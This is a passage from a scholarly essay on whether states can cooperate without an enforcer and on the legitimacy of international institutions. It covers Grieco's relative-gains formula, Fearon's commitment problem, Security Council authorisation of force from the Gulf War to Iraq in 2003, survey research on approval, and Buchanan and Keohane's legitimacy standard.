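In the 1980s a group of scholars now called liberal institutionalists argued that states could often cooperate without an enforcer. Two books from 1984, Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* and Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony*, started from the realists' own premises of anarchy and self-interest. Suppose two states have each promised restraint. Each gets 3 if both keep the promise and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But if the rounds continue, and each side stops cooperating for good once the other has cheated, a cheat gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 3 every time. Neither side gains by cheating if both value each round at least half as much as the one before it. International institutions can help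 by making cheating easier to see.

This reasoning is hard to apply to weapons because there may be no later round. Mearsheimer (1994) pointed out in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that military power can shift fast enough for a state that cheats to decisively defeat one that kept its word.

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that the institutionalists had dealt with only part of the problem. Even if nobody cheats, one state may gain more from a deal than the other, and may later use the difference against it. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that their main aim in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative position. He expressed the idea in a formula:

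U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what the state gains from the deal, W is what its partner gains, and k is how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. If the state gains 3 and its partner gains 5, then U = 3 − 2k. With k at 0.5, the deal is worth 2 and the state accepts. With k at 2, it is worth −1 and the state refuses, even though it would have gained 3 in absolute terms. The state starts refusing when k exceeds 1.5. Grieco expected k to be lower between allies than between enemies, but never zero.

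Under the formula with k at 2, the rival could win the state over by handing back a little more than 0.2 of its 5 units, since each unit it hands back narrows the gap by two. Grieco accepted that states often balance their gains through such concessions. His objection is therefore strongest where the gains can't be transferred, as when one side learns something from the deal that it can't unlearn.

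Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that the formula doesn't match Grieco's description of it. Grieco wrote that a state will refuse a deal if its partner gains relatively more. But if a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, then U is 0.5 and the state should accept. Lieshout's more important objection was that Grieco overlooked what would happen without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an alliance even if its ally gains far more.

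This matters for catastrophic risks. Suppose that without the agreement each of the two states would lose 50 to a disaster. Compared with that outcome, the deal is worth 53 to one and 55 to the other, and the first state refuses only if k exceeds 26.5. If the first state would instead lose 50 and its rival 200, the deal is worth 53 and 205, and the first state refuses if k exceeds about 0.35. A common danger therefore weakens Grieco's objection when it threatens rivals about equally, but when it mainly threatens one of them, the other might prefer to let it happen.

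Charles Glaser, himself a realist, questioned whether refusing to cooperate is the cautious choice. His *Realists as Optimists* appeared in the same issue of *International Security* as Mearsheimer's article. A government that rejects an arms agreement for fear of cheating usually gets an arms race, which it might lose. Cooperation can therefore be a form of self-help. Glaser also argued that security depends on being able to defend oneself, not on having more weapons than everyone else. If two rivals both give up weapons suited to surprise attack, both become safer, and neither has reason to resent the other's gain. This works best when defence is easier than attack and each side can tell the two kinds of weapon apart, so it works less well for uranium enrichment, which serves both reactors and bombs.

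Institutionalists expected small groups of states to cooperate more easily because their members can watch one another. Grieco expected larger groups to do better, since badly lopsided gains are less likely in them. Fear of unequal gains should then be worst when two dominant powers face each other, as in 1946. However, it is hard to measure this fear, which k represents, except from the choices that k is supposed to explain.

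### Institutions and the distribution of power

Mearsheimer's article was mainly an attack on the hopes that Western governments placed in international institutions after the Cold War. He began with five assumptions: the system is anarchic, every state has some ability to attack, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. He argued that no single assumption makes states aggressive, but that together they lead states to fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much relative power as they can, whereas Grieco held that states only want to avoid falling behind.

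On this view, the strongest states create and shape institutions to keep or increase their share of power. Mearsheimer defined an institution as a set of rules for how states should cooperate and compete, and stressed that states must choose to obey them. His main example was NATO, which he described as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat. He credited the peace in Cold War Europe to the balance between the two superpowers rather than to the alliance itself. He agreed that rivals sometimes cooperate, as the superpowers did when they signed arms control agreements, but he thought such deals were possible because they roughly reflected the distribution of power and dealt with the fear of cheating.

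The Non-Proliferation Treaty supports him only up to a point, since the superpowers drafted its unequal terms but smaller states won changes to them.

Mearsheimer argued that governments spend so much on institutions that make little difference because American policymakers disliked realism and preferred a more comforting theory. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, found this hard to reconcile with the dominance of realist ideas in policy debates. They argued instead that governments value institutions for the information they provide. Governments that can't tell whether others are complying, or how much others are gaining, miss agreements that would benefit them. An institution that reports on both can make a deal possible. Its reports are most valuable when states fear cheating or unequal gains, so these fears, which were the realists' two main reasons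 for pessimism, would be reasons to build institutions.

Historical evidence also counts against the strong version of Mearsheimer's claim. Ruggie (1995) pointed out that American policymakers after 1945 had definite aims for the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and that realists consistently opposed them. That opposition would be odd if the institutions simply followed from American power. In a 1992 study of the Falklands War, Lisa Martin found that Britain kept most of its European partners supporting sanctions on Argentina partly by linking the issue to other business in the European Community. This shows an institution affecting policy in wartime, but because the sanctions were economic and the states were already close allies, it is weak evidence on whether an institution could restrain a great power that thought its survival was at stake.

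A strong state can create an institution for its own purposes and still be unable to control everything the institution does. An inspector's report reassures a suspicious government only if the institution's most powerful member can't dictate its findings. That member therefore has a reason to give inspectors some independence, even if it chose the rules they enforce.

### Shifting power and the commitment problem

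Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that there is almost always a peaceful bargain that would suit both sides, because war destroys things they could have divided. This challenged realists as well as their critics. Realists had often held that rational states fight when no such bargain exists. Fearon thought only two mechanisms could adequately explain why rational states miss it. States may have private information about their strength and resolve, along with reasons to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over atomic weapons. A rival's growing power can lead to preventive war, but only if the rival can't credibly promise not to exploit that power later.

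Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The stronger state has a 0.7 chance of winning a war today, so it can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from fighting, and its rival can expect 20. Both would do better with an agreement that gives the stronger state 70 and the rival 30. Next year, however, the rival will have grown and will have the 0.7 chance of winning.

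| Situation | Stronger state's chance of winning | Its value for war | Rival's value for war | Shares for the stronger state that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.70 | 60 | 20 | 60 to 80 |
| After unchecked growth | 0.30 | 20 | 60 | 20 to 40 |
| After limited growth | 0.55 | 45 | 35 | 45 to 65 |

Once the rival can expect 60 from war, it won't settle for less, which leaves the state that is stronger today with at most 40. That state can expect 60 if it attacks now, so it attacks rather than waits. The rival would promise today to settle for 30 next year, but nobody could hold it to the promise. An authority able to enforce the promise would benefit both sides, but Waltz argues that no such authority exists over great powers.

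Powell (2006) warned that the idea of a commitment problem explains little without an account of how the inability to commit leads to conflict. He found a common mechanism in large, rapid shifts of power. In the example, the rival's value for war rises by 40, while war would waste only 20. A peaceful bargain could survive a shift smaller than the waste. Powell also argued that disputes over things that can't be divided are commitment problems. Some recent proposals to deter AI projects by threatening to sabotage them are based on the same fear that a rival will suddenly grow more powerful.

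Verified limits on growth could make peace possible. If inspectors could ensure that the rival's chance of winning never rose above 0.45, the stronger state could receive up to 65 next year, which is better than attacking. The limit would not guarantee peace, because the rival might still bargain hard and offer only 45. A complete freeze would remove that worry, since the stronger state could always fight a war worth 60 instead.

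Imperfect inspection can be enough. Suppose the two sides agree on a freeze that gives the stronger state a share of 70, but the rival might grow in secret and later leave it only 40. The stronger state does better to accept than to attack if the chance of this is below one in three. If secret growth would leave it with nothing, the chance has to be below one in seven. The American negotiators of 1947 had insisted on strict controls for much the same reason.

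The rival could also make a concession in advance. If it permanently gave up something worth a little over 20 today, the stronger state would have no reason to attack, and the rival would still do better than by fighting. But sometimes the concession shifts the balance of power. Fearon gave the example of Finland, which the Soviet Union invaded in 1939 after the Finns refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad. They refused partly because they feared that he would use the islands to press for more.

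The example assumes that both sides know the odds, that power shifts only once, and that a war settles the dispute permanently. In reality, a strike on a rival's weapons programme may only delay it, and the attacker may have to strike again against better defences, so 60 would be too high a value for attacking now. The example also assumes a low cost of war. If war cost each side more than 20, the stronger state could do better by waiting, if it got good terms. Nuclear retaliation raises the cost far above that level, which is why a preventive attack is most tempting before the rival has a working deterrent. The example also leaves out the burden of arming in peacetime. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, argued that anarchy leaves states worse off even when nobody attacks, because arming to deter others makes the existing peace less valuable to them.

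### Whether failure would make shared authority illegitimate

Waltz, Grieco and Fearon argued that shared authority would be hard to create or keep. None of their arguments implies that it would be wrong. Fearon's suggests the opposite, because in his account of preventive war both sides would want an enforcer if they could have one. In Grieco's account, states would join an institution that divided its gains acceptably. Waltz came closer to questioning legitimacy itself, since he thought that authority between states reflected little more than their capabilities.

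Mearsheimer's argument most weakens claims of procedural legitimacy. If the strongest states write the rules and decide the results, a vote in favour of their plans gives the losers little reason to accept them. But he was explaining how institutions behave, and an institution that powerful states created for selfish reasons might still treat its members fairly. Any judgement of its fairness has to rest on its rules and conduct.

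These arguments support a right to act alone only with a further premise about what governments owe their citizens. Morgenthau supplied one when he wrote that a person may sacrifice himself for a principle but a government has no right to sacrifice the people in its care. On this view, a government that entrusted its citizens' survival to a body unable to protect them would exceed its authority. But the premise gives that government no authority over foreigners, and the same duty would require their own governments to resist it. The duty would also require a government to join an inspected agreement that offered its citizens a better chance of survival than an arms race or a preventive war.

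## 1990 to 2005: Security Council approval for the use of force

The United States spent much of autumn 1990 seeking the Security Council's approval to fight Iraq, which it had little reason to do if Mearsheimer was right that institutions mostly reflect the power of their strongest members. Over the next thirteen years, American governments went to war at different times with the Council's approval, without asking for it, and after failing to get it.

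### The Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The Security Council demanded that it withdraw the same day and imposed a trade embargo four days later. On 29 November the Council passed Resolution 678, which gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave. If it did not, states cooperating with Kuwait could use "all necessary means" to enforce the demand and restore peace in the area. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained.

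The UN Charter's drafters expected members to place forces at the Security Council's disposal, directed by the permanent members' chiefs of staff. Cold War disputes prevented this, so in 1990 the Council instead authorized states to use force against Iraq. The United States commanded the coalition, chose the targets and decided when to stop. It only had to keep the Council informed.

The coalition may not have needed the Security Council's permission. Kuwait had suffered an armed attack and asked for help, which is enough for collective self-defence under the Charter. British prime minister Margaret Thatcher wanted to rely on that right. President George H. W. Bush preferred a vote, partly because it would help him with foreign governments and with Congress. In January 1991 the Senate authorised the war by only 52 votes to 47, so the Council's approval may have decided the result. Other governments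 paid about $54 billion of the war's $61 billion in extra costs. Most of this came from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other Gulf states, which would probably have paid anyway, but Germany and Japan contributed about $16 billion even though they did not fight.

The vote was not entirely free. The United States cut about $70 million in aid to Yemen after it voted no. China's foreign minister was received at the White House the day after his country abstained, while the United States was still restricting contacts with China because of the Tiananmen Square killings. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker later found that American aid to a country rises by an average of 59% while it holds a temporary seat on the Council. Simmons's test for silent consent requires that dissent not carry prohibitive consequences. The same test could reasonably apply to votes, and Yemen's experience suggests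 that a poor country's vote might fail it.

Resolution 678 had no end date. The Council could withdraw its permission only by passing another resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. A permanent member could therefore keep the Council's authority for a war in force on its own, even though it needed other states' agreement to obtain it.

In the 1990s the Council also began to treat crises within a single country as threats to international peace. It authorised force in Somalia in 1992 during a famine and civil war, and in Haiti in 1994 to reverse a coup. Governments increasingly expected an intervention to have an international body's approval. Nearly every armed humanitarian intervention since the Cold War has had such approval, though not always from the Council (Chu 2025, *Social Cues*).

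### Kosovo and the formula "illegal but legitimate"

In 1998 Yugoslav and Serbian forces fighting Albanian separatists in Kosovo drove more than 200,000 people from their homes. The Council demanded a ceasefire, but Russia and China made clear that they would veto the use of force. NATO, the Western military alliance, began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 without asking the Council for a vote and continued for 78 days. Two days into the campaign Russia proposed a resolution demanding an end to it. The resolution failed by twelve votes to three, with only Russia, China and Namibia in favour.

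The Council's refusal to condemn the war in that vote did not authorise it, though supporters of the war sometimes treat the vote as approval after the fact. Opinion outside the Council was less favourable to the war. In April 2000 the Group of 77, which represents more than 130 developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention as having no basis in the Charter.

The Swedish government set up an independent commission to judge the war, led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham. In *The Kosovo Report* (2000), the commission called the intervention "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Council had not approved it, but the commission considered it legitimate because diplomacy had run out and the war freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression. This reasoning relies on necessity and results rather than procedure.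 But the results were mixed. During the bombing, Yugoslav forces drove about 860,000 people out of Kosovo, though most returned within weeks of the Yugoslav withdrawal.

The commission wanted to bring law and legitimacy into line, so it proposed principles for the General Assembly to adopt. Under these principles, an intervention would need to respond to severe abuses, aim to protect the victims, and have a reasonable chance of ending their suffering quickly. Most NATO governments preferred to call Kosovo a special case that set no precedent.

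NATO governments could not stop others from using their intervention in Kosovo as a precedent. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that Russia later cited the "illegal but legitimate" arguments to support its annexation of Crimea in 2014 and invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In March 2014 President Vladimir Putin told the Russian parliament that Western governments had created the precedent themselves when they accepted Kosovo's separation from Serbia. In February 2022 his formal legal claim was self-defence, but he also said that Russia was protecting people in eastern Ukraine from genocide, and he reminded his audience that NATO had bombed Belgrade without the Council's approval.

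Russia's actions in Ukraine bore little resemblance to NATO's intervention in Kosovo. United Nations human rights monitors found that attacks on ethnic Russians in Crimea had been neither systematic nor widespread, and no NATO country annexed Kosovo as Russia annexed Crimea. In March 2022 the General Assembly condemned the invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5, so most governments could evidently distinguish a weak use of the Kosovo argument from a strong one. The International Court of Justice said it had seen no evidence of the genocide Russia alleged and ordered Russia, by 13 votes to 2, to suspend its operations.

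The Goldstone commission's formula, that NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia was "illegal but legitimate", lets a state set procedure aside when the need is great enough and leaves that state to decide whether it is. Others could judge that decision only once the fighting had started, and the commission published its own findings more than a year after the bombing ended. Russia might well have invaded Ukraine if NATO had never bombed Yugoslavia, since governments rarely lack a pretext. But Kosovo gave it a ready answer to Western complaints, which carried some weight with countries that had opposed NATO's war. An exception to procedure would be harder to abuse if someone other than the intervening state had to decide beforehand whether it applied.

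### Iraq, 2003

The ceasefire that ended the Gulf War required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. United Nations inspectors oversaw the destruction of much of this arsenal before they left in December 1998. In November 2002 the Security Council voted 15 to 0 for Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, offered it a final chance to comply and warned of "serious consequences". The American ambassador assured the other members that the text contained no hidden trigger for war.

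Inspectors returned that month. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, said he needed months to finish. The United States, Britain and Spain were meanwhile seeking a further resolution to clear the way for an invasion. They needed nine votes but could count on only four, and France had promised a veto. They withdrew the draft on 17 March. Three days later American and British forces invaded, with smaller contingents from Australia and Poland.

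Britain argued that it already had the Council's permission to invade Iraq. Resolution 678 had authorized force to free Kuwait, and in Britain's view the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended that authority, which Iraq's material breach then revived. Most international lawyers disagreed, because the ceasefire was the Council's own and only the Council could end it. Most Council members did not support the invasion, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan later called it illegal.

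The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country for the weapons. It reported in the autumn of 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi president, hoped to resume some of this work after sanctions ended.

The search for weapons suggests that the Council had lived up to its responsibilities, contrary to what President George W. Bush said on the eve of the war. The governments that asked for more time were right about what further inspection would have found, although they had no better information than the United States and Britain. French and German officials also suspected that Iraq was hiding something, but they did not think suspicion justified a war. Because the United States and Britain needed votes from states with different interests,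 their evidence faced a harder test in the Council than it had at home.

The Council has also failed by doing too little. In April 1994, as the genocide in Rwanda began, it withdrew most of its peacekeepers, and more than half a million people died before the killing stopped. No powerful state wanted to intervene, so the veto was not the cause. Requiring broad agreement can prevent a mistaken war, but it does not make states willing to intervene when force is justified.

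### Five criteria for using force

In late 2003 Annan asked sixteen former officials and diplomats, at least one from each permanent member, to review the rules. The High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change published its report, *A More Secure World*, in December 2004. The Panel accepted that a state may strike first against an imminent attack. But it said that a state that wants to use preventive force against a more distant danger, such as a hostile government building a nuclear weapon, should take its evidence to the Council. The Panel thought any other rule would be too dangerous to the general peace, because allowing one state to act without the Council's approval would mean allowing every state to do so.

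It then proposed five criteria for the Council to consider when deciding whether to authorise force. The table applies them to Iraq, using what governments knew in March 2003.

| Criterion | What it asks | Iraq in March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of threat | Is the threatened harm clear and serious enough to justify force? | Serious if the claims were true, but inspectors had not confirmed them |
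| Proper purpose | Is the main aim to halt or avert the threat? | Disarmament was the stated aim, though American leaders also wanted a new government |
| Last resort | Are there reasonable grounds to think other measures will fail? | No, because inspectors were at work and asking for more time |
| Proportional means | Is the force the minimum needed to meet the threat? | Doubtful, since the plan was to conquer and occupy the whole country |
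| Balance of consequences | Is success reasonably likely, and would acting probably do less harm than not acting? | Doubtful, since the coalition had planned poorly for the occupation |

The invasion of Iraq clearly fails the test of last resort, even without the later discovery that there were no stockpiles. The first criterion, whether the threat is clear, is harder to apply. British and American leaders said that it was, and inspectors could have proved them wrong if given time, but a checklist could not. The criteria therefore work best when an independent source can establish the facts, and they work poorly when the danger leaves no time for that.

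Governments never adopted the criteria for using force. The United States did not want to limit its freedom to act, while some other states feared that a list of conditions would make force easier to justify. The World Summit of September 2005 left the criteria out. It endorsed a responsibility to protect people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, but left any use of force for that purpose to the Security Council. Buchanan and Keohane had proposed in 2004 that states be held accountable for preventive force both before and after using it.

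### Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative

The Council also began to make general rules. In early 2004 the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to other countries through a private network of suppliers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restrains governments but has few provisions on smugglers or terrorists. On 28 April the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under its binding Chapter VII powers. The resolution required every state to pass and enforce laws to stop private groups from making, acquiring or moving nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the means to deliver them. States also had to secure sensitive materials, police their borders and control exports.

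With Resolution 1540, the Council's fifteen members wrote law for all 191 states then in the United Nations. The Council had done this once before, in its rules on terrorist finance after the attacks of September 2001. On the usual view, the Council handles particular threats, while general rules come from treaties that each state may decline. But Resolution 1540 named no country or crisis and had no end date. India objected that lawmaking by the Council could upset its balance with the General Assembly. Pakistan argued that a body in which five states hold a veto should not create duties for everyone else, though Pakistan was on the Council at the time and voted for the resolution. The five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, had negotiated the text among themselves for months before showing it to the ten elected members.

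Supporters could answer that every member of the United Nations had agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. This is a better defence against the charge of illegality than against the charge of unfairness, because few of the governments that signed the Charter can have expected the Council to write their export laws. A stronger defence is that the Council could act faster than governments could conclude a treaty. Governments began negotiating a treaty against nuclear terrorism in 1998, and it did not take effect until 2007.

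The sponsors also made concessions. They held an open meeting at which about fifty states spoke, and they added assurances that the resolution would not override existing treaties. Each state could choose its own laws, and the committee that oversees the resolution could not punish anyone. By 2016, all but 17 of the 193 members had sent the committee at least one report. That indicates that states widely accepted the duty to report, though a report doesn't show that a government guards its laboratories well.

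In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded a ship in the Arabian Sea, the *So San*, and found fifteen North Korean Scud missiles on their way to Yemen. No law allowed anyone to keep the missiles, so the United States let the ship go. In May 2003 President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, a voluntary arrangement, and that September eleven governments agreed on its principles. Participants pledge to stop and search suspect ships that fly their flag or enter their waters, and to consider letting other participants board their ships elsewhere. The initiative has no treaty, voting rules or headquarters, and it gives nobody new legal powers.

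In October 2003 a German ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying centrifuge parts from Khan's network to Libya when it diverted to Italy at the request of the American and German governments. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. American officials credited the seizure for that decision, but Libya had already opened talks with Britain and the United States in March, so the seizure's effect is hard to judge.

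More than a hundred states now support the Proliferation Security Initiative. Because it binds only states that choose to take part, it is not open to the charge of legislating for other states. But China, India and Indonesia have stayed out, and participants usually cannot board a foreign ship on the high seas without the consent of the country whose flag it flies. Resolution 1540 applies even to countries that never consented to it, which makes it more useful against smugglers but harder to justify.

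### Does approval raise support for war?

Comparing these cases cannot isolate the effect of the Council's approval, because the wars differed in many other ways. Political scientists have tried to measure that effect with polls and experiments.

Chapman and Reiter (2004), in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect*, studied the jump in a president's approval rating that often follows a military crisis. They used regression to separate the influence of the Council's support from that of other factors in every militarised dispute between the United States and another state from 1945 to 2001. The Council's support increased the jump by as much as 9 percentage points, an effect unique to the Council. But the Council rarely endorsed American force before 1990, so the estimate depends on few cases. Presidents may also find it easier to win the Council's support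 for wars that voters already like.

Experiments avoid that difficulty by assigning approval at random. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (2011), Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues described a hypothetical American intervention in East Timor to a national sample of Americans. According to Chu's review of the experiment, endorsement by both the Council and NATO raised support by about 24 to 27 points. Respondents heard either that both bodies had approved or that neither had, so the effects of the two endorsements cannot be separated. In a 2012 study, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz also found that Americans are more willing to support a war the Council has endorsed.

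Chu compared the effects of NATO and Security Council endorsements in a series of surveys about humanitarian intervention. Among 1,000 Americans, support was about 30 points higher when both bodies endorsed the operation than when both opposed it. NATO's endorsement raised support even when the Council had already approved, but the Council's endorsement added little if NATO had already approved. The same pattern appeared among 7,852 people in Japan, which isn't a member of NATO. Among 103 British members of parliament, 47% said they would be more likely to support an intervention with only NATO's approval, and 21% chose one with only the Council's.

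In old polls, Americans' support for interventions was loosely related to institutional backing. Support averaged 31% for the interventions in Rwanda and Syria, which had no such backing when pollsters asked, 53% for Kosovo, which had only NATO's, and 55% for four operations approved by the Security Council. But support for those four ranged from 34% for Haiti to 74% for Somalia, so the details of a crisis can matter more than who approved the response.

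The surveys measure sociological legitimacy for wars that did not threaten the respondents' own safety. A public that feared for its survival might care much less about whether the Security Council had approved the use of force.

### Why approval might matter

Approval could affect public support on moral grounds, if people think it wrong or unlawful to attack without it. Moral views do seem to shape opinion on war. An experiment in *A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger, 2026) found that Americans take a moral position on intervention and don't only weigh costs against the chance of success. The Council's legal standing appears to matter less. Fewer than a quarter of Chu's American respondents knew that it alone could authorise such an intervention, and NATO's endorsement swayed both those who knew this and those who did not. In another experiment, Chu told about half the participants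 that the law required the Council's approval. This lowered support when both the Council and NATO opposed the war, but the effect largely disappeared when NATO was in favour.

Grieco and colleagues see approval as a second opinion. Voters know that their president may exaggerate a threat, so they learn something when foreign governments examine the plan and agree with it. Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* applies similar reasoning to foreign leaders and publics. The Council's members have varied interests, so their agreement suggests that the state using force has limited aims and that the consequences will be tolerable. By this reasoning, a body that often refuses should be more persuasive than one that usually agrees. Chu's Japanese respondents saw the Council as much harder to convince than NATO, yet NATO influenced them more. Among those who most distrusted American judgment about force,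 NATO's endorsement raised support by 14 points and the Council's by 2 or 3. This suggests that these sceptics wanted reassurance, but they did not look to the more independent body for it.

Burden-sharing would explain the money that Germany and Japan paid in 1991, but it explains less of what voters think. NATO's influence on Chu's respondents did not depend on whether they associated the alliance with military strength, and that influence persisted when the survey ruled out any change in the war's expected costs and benefits.

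Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, argues that after the Cold War no state could restrain the United States alone, and none would risk opposing it without knowing that others would too. Governments therefore needed a shared signal of when American force had gone too far, and the Council's decisions provided one. Voeten compares this to a pact among elites, who tolerate a strong ruler as long as the ruler stays within limits they have agreed to defend together. The Council can provide this signal without being fair or representative, as long as the main powers expect one another to take its decisions seriously. This would explain why the United States sought the Soviet Union's vote in 1990 for a war it could have called self-defence.

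The invasion of Iraq without Council approval tested the pact, and other governments responded weakly. Turkey's parliament narrowly failed to approve the passage of American troops, and France and Germany refused to take part. But no government imposed sanctions on the United States, and in May 2003 the Council itself recognised American and British authority over occupied Iraq.

Chu argues that approval works mainly as a signal from one's own group, and that democracies respond to NATO because they see it as representing countries like themselves. In a survey of 1,839 Egyptians, neither NATO's endorsement nor the Security Council's had a clear effect on support for an American intervention, while the Arab League's raised it by almost 6 points. In an experiment by Atsushi Tago and Maki Ikeda, Japanese support for American action was about as high when Russia and China vetoed it as when the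 Council approved it unanimously. Tago and Ikeda concluded that people gave the United States credit for seeking approval, but Chu suggests that they discounted the Russian and Chinese votes. If Chu is right, approval from a group of allies can persuade the allies' citizens while doing little to persuade anyone else, just as the vote for Baruch's plan did little to persuade Moscow.

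## 2004 to 2024: standards for a legitimate global institution

Polls can show which bodies people trust to approve a war, but not whether those bodies deserve that trust. After the invasion of Iraq, philosophers and political scientists tried to work out what would make an international institution deserve it. Buchanan and Keohane gave one of the fullest answers in 2006. They first rejected the two simplest tests, state consent and global democracy.

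### Why consent and global democracy fall short

A defender of state consent might concede that a tyranny has no right to rule that it could pass on to an institution, but still argue that requiring every state's consent protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane reply that this requirement would also let any tyranny deny an institution its legitimacy. They add that weak states hold the majority in international bodies and usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside them. This reply works well for trade, but less well for the 1946 atomic plan, which would have put the Soviet Union, a great power, in the minority. The Soviet Union had reason to fear that institution more than its absence.

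The consent of democratic states is a more plausible test, but still not enough. A small democracy can hardly refuse to join the World Trade Organization, because staying out would do it too much harm. Officials make many decisions that voters never see, and the chain from voter to official is longer in an international body than in a national government. Democratic governments also answer to their own citizens, so their consent does little to protect foreigners whom a decision may harm. Buchanan and Keohane therefore claim only that an institution is probably illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. There are exceptions. For example, a body created to restrain unjust wars would not lose its legitimacy because a democracy fighting such a war objected.

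Buchanan and Keohane conclude that institutions with narrower powers need a standard of legitimacy other than global democracy, which would give everyone an equal say. There is no worldwide public that regularly debates common problems, and no agreement that the world should decide such things together. Niebuhr had also pointed to this missing community. A federation of existing states would include many undemocratic governments.

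### What the standard requires

Besides the consent of democracies, the standard has three substantive tests. The mildest, minimal moral acceptability, requires that an institution not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence. Failing to prevent a harm does not automatically breach this test. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assigning a duty to an institution just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. By this reasoning, a space agency that could deflect an asteroid but didn't would lose legitimacy only if someone could show that deflecting it was the agency's duty.

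Comparative benefit requires the institution to provide something that states could not get without it. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and would not cost too much to set up. Institutional integrity requires its conduct to roughly match its own rules and stated aims. The United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food, failed this test badly. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil through it, and more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

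Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these tests, so the standard also requires openness. Accountability alone is not enough, since the World Bank has long been accountable to its largest donors and this may only entrench its faults. People outside an institution must be able to challenge its goals, who holds it to account, and by what criteria. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds the information needed to judge it to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. They expect journalists, campaigners and experts to each hold different information about the institution. Its officials can't predict when someone will combine it, which gives them a reason to behave well.

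The more of these tests an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. It might fail one or two and still be legitimate if no workable alternative exists, the situation without it would be grim, and it has the means and the will to correct the fault. So a body that will predictably fail to avert a catastrophe is not necessarily illegitimate, but it must be trying to improve even when there is no alternative to it.

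Openness is the hardest requirement to apply to catastrophic risks. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to it, but they argue that more public discussion can correct the harms of too much transparency. That may be true of trade talks, but discussion can't correct the harm of publishing a bomb design or instructions for making a pathogen, because nobody can withdraw them afterward. An institution that handled such secrets would need trusted outsiders with access to them, and others would have to decide which outsiders to trust.

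Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, objected that the standard treats political disagreements as gaps in knowledge, and inequalities of power as anomalies when they shape international institutions from the start. The atomic negotiations support him, since Gromyko understood how the proposed authority would work and objected to who would control it. However, better information can narrow a dispute without ending it. Inspectors could have settled whether Iraq had chemical weapons, but not whether the United States should have had the right to invade if it did.

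### The Security Council's score

The Security Council has a mixed record by this standard. Its permanent members do most of their important bargaining in private. They could argue that they would never agree in public, and Buchanan and Keohane concede that open negotiation can encourage posturing. But no court can overturn the Council's decisions, and a permanent member usually faces few consequences for a veto. The Council has done better at revising its aims, since it now treats the protection of human rights as part of its work.

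The UN Security Council has generally avoided committing serious abuses, but it stood by during mass killing in Rwanda and Darfur, which counts heavily against its integrity. Its comparative benefit is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same decades without it. Nuclear weapons and changing attitudes to war may explain much of the decline in wars between great powers. However, studies of peacekeeping, which the Council authorises, find that peacekeeping missions help prevent a return to fighting after civil wars.

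When Buchanan and Keohane applied their standard to the Council in 2011, they judged it legitimate but badly flawed, and denied that it had an exclusive right to authorise intervention. In their view, if the Council keeps failing at one of its main tasks, stops others from doing it and shows little prospect of reform, others may try to build something better, as long as the attempt is likely to work and unlikely to do serious harm. This seems right for massacres, where the Council has a long record. It has done much less about dangers to the whole world, so the case for or against an alternative there has to rest more on the Council's rules than on its results.

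### Preventive force with a review afterwards

Buchanan and Keohane's *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) had already proposed an alternative for the hardest case, preventive attacks. Waiting brings better evidence of a threat but can make the threat harder to stop. Britain and France had more reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by then Germany was far harder to stop.

Under the proposal, a government that wanted to attack would first enter a contract with a diverse group of states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body judge its conduct afterwards. That body would check the earlier statements of supporters and opponents and assess whether the attack was proportionate. States could face penalties for launching an unjustified war or for opposing a justified one. If the Council blocked the attack, the government could take its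 case to a coalition of democratic states, which would hold its own reviews before and after any attack.

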